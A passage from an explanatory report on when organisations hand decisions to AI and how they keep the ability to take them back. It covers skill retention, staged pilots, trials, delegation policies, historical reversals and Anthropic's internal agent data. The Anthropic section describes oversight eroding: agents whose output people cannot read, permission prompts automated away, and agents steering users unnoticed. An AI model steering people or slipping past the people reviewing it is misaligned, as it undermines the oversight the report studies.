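That is too good to expect in practice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed six sets of real decisions about skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitics and whether defendants would be rearrested. Their procedure was between 2 and 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the AI alone was more accurate than the procedure in all six sets, partly because people and machines tend to get the same cases wrong.

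Suppose that each examiner also gets wrong half of the 40 cases the system gets wrong, and that when one examiner errs on a case the system got right, a second examiner repeats the mistake 30% of the time. The procedure would leave about 60 errors, 20 more than the system alone but half as many as the examiners alone. It is therefore better for keeping people in practice with relatively few extra errors than for improving on the system's accuracy.

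Blind decisions also let the office learn how well the system is working, which option value requires. If the system's error rate on ordinary claims doubled to 4%, disagreements would rise from about 155 a month to about 190, assuming the system's mistakes are unrelated to people's. The monthly number usually varies by about 12 in either direction by chance, so the office would probably notice the increase within a month or two.

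A reserve can also prevent errors once the system has failed. Suppose a failing system gets 10% of ordinary claims wrong. If it decides all 8,000 claims a month, it makes 320 more errors a month than examiners would. Under Plan A, the office needs two years to train 32 examiners. If the first 16 take over half the claims after a year, the extra errors fall to 160 a month in the second year, for a total of 5,760 over the two years. Under Plan B, the system decides 6,000 claims a month during six months of training and makes 1,440 extra errors, which is 4,320 fewer. If the chance of failure is 25%, the reserve prevents an expected 1,080 errors, slightly more than the 960 it adds in a normal year.

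### Whether practice preserves skill

These sums hold only if the reserve examiners stay good at their work. Armed forces have long faced a harder version of this problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points out that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real. Airlines offer the most useful evidence, because their pilots fly with automation almost all the time and must take over when it fails.

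Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though only two ever practised without any automatic guidance. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without a navigation error. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter faulty, 12 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, although a working altimeter was in view.

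Deciding a claim is more like diagnosing a faulty altimeter than moving a control column, so the examiners' skills are probably the kind that fades. In the same study, pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. That fits the idea that people can keep some skill by closely following what the automation does, but it is only a correlation among 16 pilots.

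Recent practice seems to matter. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent flight practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. The study compared existing groups, which may differ in other ways, but it suggests that an office can't rely on the 20 years an examiner spent deciding claims before the system arrived.

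The evidence on drills is less reassuring. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with the faulty instruments than those who had not. They suspect that the training covered only a few familiar failures. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, likewise warns that many manual exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. It recommends unexpected scenarios, and practice on real flights as well as in simulators. A claims office that tested its examiners on the same ten difficult files every year would mainly be testing their memory of those files.

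No study shows how much practice is enough. The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence for the number. Plan B's figure of a quarter of ordinary claims has no such evidence, so the office would have to measure its examiners' error rate and adjust the share.

The amount of practice needed may also rise as the system improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose workers are less productive than its AI but take over when it fails. Workers learn partly from those failures, so they learn less when the AI is more reliable. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of the paper's examples, a worker must take part in 57% of the work to keep her skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 97% if it fails 2% of the time. Fully unaided practice should avoid this problem, because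 the examiner decides the claim whether or not the system would have got it right.

Staff need permission to practise, and some protection when they do. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press article on a survey of just over 20 airlines, reports that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on passenger flights. Pilots also avoid it because they fear the flight-monitoring system will flag small deviations, and the least experienced pilots practise least. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, encourages practice in its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but wants airlines to choose the conditions carefully and watch the effects. The claims office could suspend unaided practice in the week after a flood, and use the results to judge the reserve as a whole instead of ranking individual examiners.

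### Trainees, records and contracts

Plan B leaves 16 examiners, eight on ordinary claims and eight on unusual ones. If 10% leave each year, the office loses one or two a year, so two trainee posts would keep the number steady. The trainees could start on the reserve's ordinary claims, and a second reading of disagreements would catch some of their mistakes. Singh and colleagues list other ways to make beginners practise, such as requiring them to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI. The oil company Shell has early-career employees frame a problem before they use AI.

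A firm that trains an examiner can lose them to a competitor. In the model of Singh and colleagues, one firm may therefore build skills while an otherwise identical firm draws on them. If workers care little about how much a job teaches them, all firms invest less in skills than they would if nobody could leave. But a firm may invest more if workers care a lot, because a job with real practice attracts good people. If every insurer expects to recruit from the others, none may train the examiners they all need.

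Recording the reasons for decisions makes training quicker, which makes a reversal cheaper. If reserve examiners spent two minutes per claim noting the reasons for their decisions, the notes on 2,000 claims a month would cost about $2,800 in staff time. Storing the system's explanations costs almost nothing, but they may not reflect how it reached its decisions, so the office should also keep the original documents for as long as data protection law allows.

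Exportable data helps with any reversal, whether the claims go to people or to another system. The office needs the claims, along with the settings and past corrections stored in the supplier's software. A contractual right to this data is not enough, because the exported files may be incomplete or unreadable. The office can check by loading a month of exported files into other software before it signs the contract, and again every year.

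Exit terms are easier to price. In the earlier example, ending the supplier's contract early cost $300,000. If the chance of wanting to leave this year is 25%, the right to leave without that fee is worth $75,000, and the office should pay no more than that for it. The contract should also oblige the supplier to keep the system running during the handover. Even under Plan B, the office needs six months to train its new examiners, so an exit clause with 30 days' notice would leave nobody to decide most ordinary claims.

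An expiry date ends the system's authority after, say, 12 months unless the managers renew it on the basis of fresh error rates. Without one, the system keeps its authority until somebody objects. An expiry date makes a reversal easier for the manager who chose the system, because she doesn't have to announce that it failed. It can also help an organisation widen a system's authority in stages. But renewal can become a formality, and managers can't realistically let the authority lapse if nobody could take over the work. Under Plan A, a lapse would leave 8,000 claims a month without anyone to decide them, so managers would renew the authority almost regardless of the error rates.

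### The case against paying

Keeping the option to reverse can harm claimants more than it helps them. If the office kept all 32 examiners on ordinary claims for another year while it gathered evidence, it would make 320 more errors a month than the system would, or 3,840 over the year. In medicine the harm could be much greater. On the very hard cases in Microsoft's study, Microsoft's system was right more than twice as often as physicians. A hospital with a similar gap could not justify leaving patients to unaided doctors to keep the doctors in practice. It could have them practise on closed cases, or record their own diagnosis before they see the system's.

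Reserve staff also become a worse investment as AI improves. If the chance of returning ordinary claims to people falls to 5%, Plan B costs the office $450,000 a year more than it is worth. The office is then much more likely to want a better AI system than its examiners back, so exportable data and a short contract are better value than reserve staff. In the model of Singh and colleagues, a firm whose workers can't leave likewise lets their skills decline as the AI becomes more reliable. That may be rational for the firm, but its calculation leaves out the harm to customers when the AI fails.

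An organisation may also pay for a reserve that doesn't work. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. In the survey that Halldale describes, 30% of airlines said they knew little about how well their pilots could fly manually. If airlines can be this unsure about a skill they are supposed to check regularly, a claims manager has little reason to trust a reserve just because its members feel confident.

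The office could test its reserve by switching the system off for one day without warning. At 20 working days a month, about 400 ordinary claims would arrive that day, and the eight reserve examiners could decide 100 of them, leaving 300 to wait. The test would show whether the payment software still accepted a person's decision, and checking the 100 files later would give a rough error rate under pressure. It would also show that eight examiners cannot replace the system at short notice. The reserve can keep urgent claims moving and train new examiners, but the office needs a separate plan for the rest of the queue.

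## Widening the system's authority in stages and taking it back

An office depends less on its reserve while it has handed over little. In staged delegation, an organisation gives a system a little authority at first and more only after the system meets targets set in advance. People still do much of the work in the early stages, so they can take back authority over a decision within days.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

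Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system treats mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can choose only among preapproved treatments that go on the skin, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

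The pilot has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a person.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) adds that two physicians review each case in the first stage, and that the third-stage sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Before the pilot moves to the next stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians, no patient may have suffered a serious adverse event, and the state must approve in writing.

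The pilot's contract, *Agreement between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), expires after 12 months unless the parties extend it. It forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's output causes.

With only 100 patients, the 95% target is a rough test. If each patient counts once, a system that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run still has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. A system with a true agreement rate of 96%, close to what Nolla reports from earlier cases, has about a 21% chance of missing the target. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before they judge it may also agree too readily. And Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, so the company is partly evaluating its own system.

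A first stage without serious adverse events shows little about how safe the system would be alone, because two physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches a patient. It would be more informative to count the prescriptions that would have caused serious harm if nobody had changed them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers do count serious errors and find none in n cases. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

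(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean cases the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. If the invented claims office accepted 500 clean cases as enough and gave the system all 8,000 ordinary claims a month, it could still get 48 serious errors a month. The number of cases in the Utah pilot is a little uncertain, because KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering roughly the *next* 500 patients, so the total may be about 600. With 600 clean cases, the limit would be 0.5%, or 40 serious errors a month in the claims office.

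This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But to be confident of no more than eight serious errors a month, the office must find no serious errors in 3,000 claims. Paying examiners to decide those claims again costs $75,000. The office receives 3,000 ordinary claims in less than two weeks, while a small medical pilot may never include 3,000 patients. If the examiners found one serious error in the 3,000 claims, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, or 13 errors a month.

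The formula assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 30%, like the better of the invented reviewers, then finding none in 500 cases puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at 3 ÷ (500 × 0.3), or 2%, which is 160 serious errors a month. The formula also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones, but people who volunteer for an AI prescription in its first month may be healthier than those who come later.

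Checking a sample in the third stage would often miss rare errors. Suppose Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and six of them contained a serious error (both figures are invented). A 10% sample would miss all six in 53% of months. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with harm that patients recognise and report.

### Utah's earlier pilot

Utah began a similar pilot earlier in 2026 with another company, Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the company would check a random 10% of cases, according to Fortune (2026). A clean record over all 1,250 patients would lower the limit to 0.24%. John Whyte,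 chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that even a small error rate can do real harm when a system treats many people.

Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in the early results, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's renewal decisions, and that the figure rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases. With a 95% target like Nolla's, the system would have failed at 91% and passed at 97%. An organisation should therefore decide how it will count agreement before it sees any results.

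After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage. The state had heard of no serious safety incidents but lacked robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. The state's medical licensing board complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

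The early results also came from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has since begun an independent review. It would have been better to plan one from the start, but the stages at least delayed letting the system renew prescriptions on its own while these doubts remained. Five months in, physicians still had to approve each renewal.

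### A change of roles in a randomised trial

A randomised trial can show whether the old arrangement would have done better, which a clean record can't. The MASAI trial tested AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists ordinarily read every mammogram. It compared that practice with one in which an AI system gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas on the image, as Lund University explains.

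Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one arrangement or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. They then counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
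|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%. The result passed that test narrowly, but it does not prove that AI reduced interval cancers. The evidence that screening with AI found a larger share of cancers is stronger (p = 0.031). AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, without more false alarms.

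The MASAI trial is much better evidence for a new division of work than any agreement rate, because it measured the whole arrangement, including any effect the risk scores had on radiologists. But it supports only the arrangement it tested, in which a radiologist still read every scan. A hospital can't cite it to justify letting software clear low-risk women without a radiologist.

The claims office could run its own trial by assigning incoming claims at random to the old arrangement or the new one. A separate team would then make a fresh decision on a sample of claims from each group, without knowing which group a claim came from. The office could have results in months, because it wouldn't have to wait for cancers to appear.

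### Why a division needs a review date

MASAI's main result appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined, and AI had changed a lot in the meantime. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

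At that pace, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year and about 1.8 times in three months. An organisation that reviews its division of work once a year could therefore be comparing its staff with a system far less capable than those it could buy.

A longer time horizon does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes on insurance claims. Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The horizon estimates are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the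 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Naam (2026) objects more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If he is right, an office should expect much less from a new model than the benchmark suggests. But it would still need to test the model, because a division of work often depends on small differences that even much slower progress could reverse.

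In the claims office, examiners decide the unusual claims and get 16% of them wrong. Suppose that a year later, a new version of the system would get only 12% wrong. If the office's managers review only whether the system has become worse, they will leave those claims with examiners. The office will then make 80 extra errors a month and pay eight extra salaries.

The same update could make the system worse at something else. A version that reads policy clauses better may treat hail damage differently, and it was the previous version that handled the 3,000 clean claims used to justify the system's authority. The office should therefore put an updated system back at an earlier stage, if only for a few weeks. Reviewing the division every three months, and whenever the software changes, would let managers move decisions to the system or back to people.

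### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

With fixed stages, the system's authority changes only when it passes from one stage to the next. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, published in June, proposes a policy that adjusts it continually. The organisation gets one recommendation, A, from the AI and another, R, from a reference method that it has already checked. It then acts on

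αA + (1 − α)R,

where α is the AI's authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI values a repair at $4,000, the reference method values it at $3,000 and α is 0.25, the office pays $3,250. A decision to pay or refuse doesn't blend in this way. For those, an office might treat α as the share of claims that the system decides.

The policy is Bayesian, which means that the organisation holds probabilities about conditions it can't observe and revises them as evidence arrives. Suppose the claims office thinks there is a 90% chance that the current month is normal and a 10% chance that a wave of false receipts is under way. A normal month follows a normal one 95% of the time, and follows a month of fraud 20% of the time. The chance that next month is normal is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. The AI then reads the new claims, and its evidence gives a weight of 0.3 to "normal" and 0.7 to "fraud".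 By Bayes' rule, the chance that the month is normal falls to

(0.875 × 0.3) ÷ (0.875 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.7) = 75%.

Dixon combines such beliefs into a measure he calls Belief-at-Risk, equal to H(1 + D)C. H is uncertainty, which runs from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (every condition equally likely). D is how far the beliefs have moved since the last period, and C is the expected loss. In this example, if a fraudulent month costs five units and a normal one costs one, Belief-at-Risk rises from about 0.66 (assuming beliefs had previously been steady) to 1.77.

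The policy chooses α by weighing the expected gain from following the AI against several penalties. One is α times Belief-at-Risk, and another grows with the square of the distance from the reference recommendation. It also considers how today's choice affects later ones. In a simplified version for a single month, with invented weights, the office maximises

2α − α × Belief-at-Risk − α².

The best α is then (2 − Belief-at-Risk) ÷ 2. One month of suspicious claims reduces the AI's authority from 0.67 to 0.11.

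Dixon tested the policy in simulated investment markets, with AI advisers of different quality. The table gives average annual growth over 500 runs for each adviser.

| Simulated AI adviser | Reference method alone | AI alone | Adjusted authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, and then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

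The policy lowers annual growth by 2.8 percentage points when the AI is perfect, but avoids a shortfall of about 8 points when the AI fails.

Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules, using a score that rewards returns and penalises risky delegation. The policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or high-quality. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that switches back quickly to the reference method did better. The comparison favours the policy somewhat, because Dixon designed the policy around much the same goals as the score measures. On risk-adjusted investment returns alone, the policy only tied with a simple confidence threshold in average rank.

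The policy assumes that the reference method, R, is always available. If the claims office has dismissed the examiners who could decide ordinary claims, it has no R, and α can't fall to zero, whatever value the formula gives. The organisation must also know how often conditions change and how much loss each change causes, and managers have to set the penalties. In the example, the evidence that fraud has increased comes from the AI. If the false receipts fool it completely, it will give no warning, so the office also needs evidence from outside the system.

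### Triggers for review and withdrawal

An office without Dixon's mathematics can get some of the same benefit from a short list of triggers, each linked to an action. In its guidance on *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah office asks applicants to propose benchmarks for moving to the next phase, measures to monitor, and a procedure for going back a phase if results get worse. The claims office might use the following list, with invented numbers.

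| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| 12 or more errors in a monthly sample of 400 ordinary claims | Managers review the errors within a week |
| 15 or more errors in the same sample | Examiners take back the worst-affected kinds of claim |
| One serious error | The system stops deciding that kind of claim until somebody finds the cause |
| A software update or new policy wording | The system goes back one stage |
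| A court or appeals body rejects the method | The office stops using the method for everybody |
| Too few examiners remain to take claims back | The office trains more before it widens the system's authority |
| The system beats examiners on unusual claims for three months | The office tests a wider role for it |

The first two numbers allow for luck. The system normally gets 2% of ordinary claims wrong, so a sample of 400 should contain about eight errors. Even if nothing has changed, the sample will contain 12 or more errors in about one month in nine, which is why that result leads only to a review. It will contain 15 or more in less than one month in 50. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the sample will contain 12 or more errors in about 87% of months and 15 or more in about 63%. These figures assume that someone establishes the right answer for each claim in the sample.

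One serious error is enough for a withdrawal because stopping one kind of claim for a few days does little harm. But this rule gives people who want the system to keep its authority a reason to call errors minor. In the Doctronic pilot, the company supplied the analyses of disagreements between its system and its clinicians, and no reported case ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk". That may well be accurate. An office can guard against underrated errors by defining "serious" before it starts and having someone outside the project apply the definition.

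Taking work back from the system also requires people to do it. For 500 hail claims a month, that means 300 hours of work, or two full-time examiners. The office should name these examiners in advance. Someone other than the manager who chose the system should have the power to withdraw the system's authority.

### Four reversals

Four organisations that had to take back decisions or work had very different experiences. Two were companies that changed their plans, and the other two were involved in public scandals in which the worst fault was in a rule.

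| Case | What the organisation handed over | Time until reversal | Financial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank, Australia | Some customers' phone calls, to an AI voice bot | About a month after it announced job cuts | No published figure |
| Klarna, Sweden | About two-thirds of customer service chats, to an AI assistant | About 15 months, and only in part | No published figure |
| Robodebt, Australia | The calculation of welfare debts, to a formula | More than three years | Over A$1 billion in refunds and compensation |
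| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | The selection of claims for fraud checks, to a risk model | Six years or more | Billions of euros |

Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologised, and let the staff keep them.

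The bank's forecast of its workload was wrong, and nobody had to show that the bot answered calls badly. The bank reversed its decision quickly because the affected employees could see the queue of calls themselves, had a union, and mostly had not yet left. It could not restore their confidence that it had checked the facts before cutting their jobs.

Klarna, a payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant still handled most chats, so Klarna adjusted the division of work between people and AI but did not abandon it.

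Outside firms had employed many of Klarna's agents, so Klarna could easily reduce their number and fairly easily hire more. But new agents lack what their predecessors had learned about Klarna's customers. Nobody outside the company can tell how much quality fell, because Klarna published response times and savings in 2024 but no comparable measure of the decline. Siemiatkowski blamed a management priority, but the assistant may also have handled some difficult conversations badly, and the two causes are hard to separate in this case.

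From 2016, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt, which used no AI in the modern sense. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported while receiving benefits. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then correctly claim benefits for the other half, while earning nothing. The formula would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden earnings and to owe money. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

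The fault was in the formula and in the government's decision to treat its result as proof, so a test of whether the software applied the formula correctly would not have revealed it. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method lacked a legal basis, and members of an appeals tribunal began rejecting debts based on it in 2017. The government did not challenge those rulings in court, but it kept using the method until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. A rule suspending the method for everybody after one adverse ruling would have ended Robodebt more than two years earlier.

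By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. It refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more. Two mothers told the royal commission into the scheme that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to score the risk of applications for childcare benefits, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the algorithm used foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that officials were not told why an application had scored high. They had the formal authority to clear a family but little information with which to question the score.

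The model affected which parents came under suspicion, but it was mostly an older rule that ruined families. The authority required parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs to repay the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove a payment of €500 might owe all €10,000. A more accurate risk model would have selected different families for the same penalty. Officials also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. The country's highest administrative court upheld the repayment rule until October 2019, so for years an appeal gave parents little protection.

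The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017. A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament then exposed the wider scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, but officials were still working through claims years later, partly because they had to reconstruct what had happened in each family. Some parents had lost their homes or their marriages. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children of affected parents whom the authorities had removed from their homes. That count does not show how many of the removals the debts caused, and for many families the surviving records could not establish the cause.

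## How AI companies and their customers divide the work

AI developers use their own systems heavily, and some now publish figures on how they divide work between staff and AI. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which gains if customers believe AI does a lot of useful work. Its logs record what people and agents did, though the company decides what to count. Its interviews help explain why people work as they do, but depend on what people remember and are willing to say.

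### More output than people can read

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's own workforce using employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean machine-learning forum, gives the ratio of agent hours to employee hours for research staff as 19 to one and explains the calculation. Wilmers and colleagues assumed that each employee worked a 40-hour week. For agents, they added up the sessions that employees had started, including helper agents' time, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. An engineer who leaves five agents running during an hour-long meeting therefore adds five agent hours. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*,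 the ratio excludes agents that run entirely on their own, so the full total of agent hours is higher. But hours are a poor measure of work, since a slow agent takes more of them than a fast one to do the same job.

Engineers also each submit about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who started using agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters' code output grew much more. Engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. Adoption wasn't random, as the researchers acknowledge, and some engineers may have started using agents when they had more code to write.

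People can't read most of what these agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee reading 250 words a minute would need to read a week's output from her own agents. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
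| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through 2.4% of them. She doesn't need to read everything, because much of the text is intermediate work and automatic tests can check some of the code. But that speed is for ordinary prose, and checking a contract or a program takes longer.

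Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Doubling the agents' speed would therefore shorten a session by only 10%, while halving people's response time would shorten it by 40%.

Hochstein points out that the report never discusses whether idle agents matter to the business. An idle agent probably costs little. The greater danger is that people will clear the queue by thinking less about each answer, or that companies will stop requiring agents to ask. Anthropic has already let software take over most permission prompts on several Claude Code plans, after testers in its own trial approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

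People may also spend their attention on the wrong requests. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help as urgently with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. Exception review has the same weakness if the system marks every case as urgent, because the reviewer must then work out which cases really are. Hochstein relates this to a paper from more than twenty years ago by Gary Klein and colleagues, who argued that automation works well in a team only if it can take account of what the people are doing and intend to do.

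Anthropic's employees have responded by managing their agents more actively. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and having one agent review another's work. Its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%, according to an AI classifier that read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. The figures do not measure working time. Some staff also use an agent to sort the requests that other agents send. This saves attention, but an employee who sees only the requests it passes on has let it decide what reaches her.

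### Which decisions people keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in programming work, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

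Each instruction led to about ten actions by Claude and 2,400 words of output. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. People who handed over the planning therefore also had fewer chances to step in.

If the invented claims office had a system that wrote a 2,400-word report on every claim, a reviewer with 12 minutes per claim would spend almost ten of them reading it and have less than two and a half minutes for the original documents.

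The 70% figure may overstate how much people control. If Claude suggests an approach and the user agrees, the classifier may credit the user with a decision that Claude largely shaped. Most participants in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues did not notice or mention how far their agent had steered them. The figure also counts trivial and important decisions equally.

The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions. In September 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", in which Claude does a whole piece of work.

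Users who understood the task got more out of Claude. The classifier rated each user's expertise from the transcript, and the next table compares the two ends of the scale. "Verified success" requires hard evidence, such as passing tests.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per instruction | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% |

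Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a person directing an agent needs working knowledge of the subject more than mastery. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. On this evidence, an insurer might get better results from a claims agent directed by an experienced examiner than from one directed by a programmer who knows little about claims.

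One weakness is that the same transcripts supplied both the expertise ratings and most of the evidence of success. A user whom Claude keeps correcting looks like a novice, and a session full of corrections is also more likely to fail. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, but this does not remove the problem. It also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory said in January 2026 that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks, which made human oversight of them more valuable. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) added that Anthropic had an interest in portraying the technology as revolutionary, and that the technology was improving quickly. A division of work based on Claude's weaknesses in January may therefore already be out of date.

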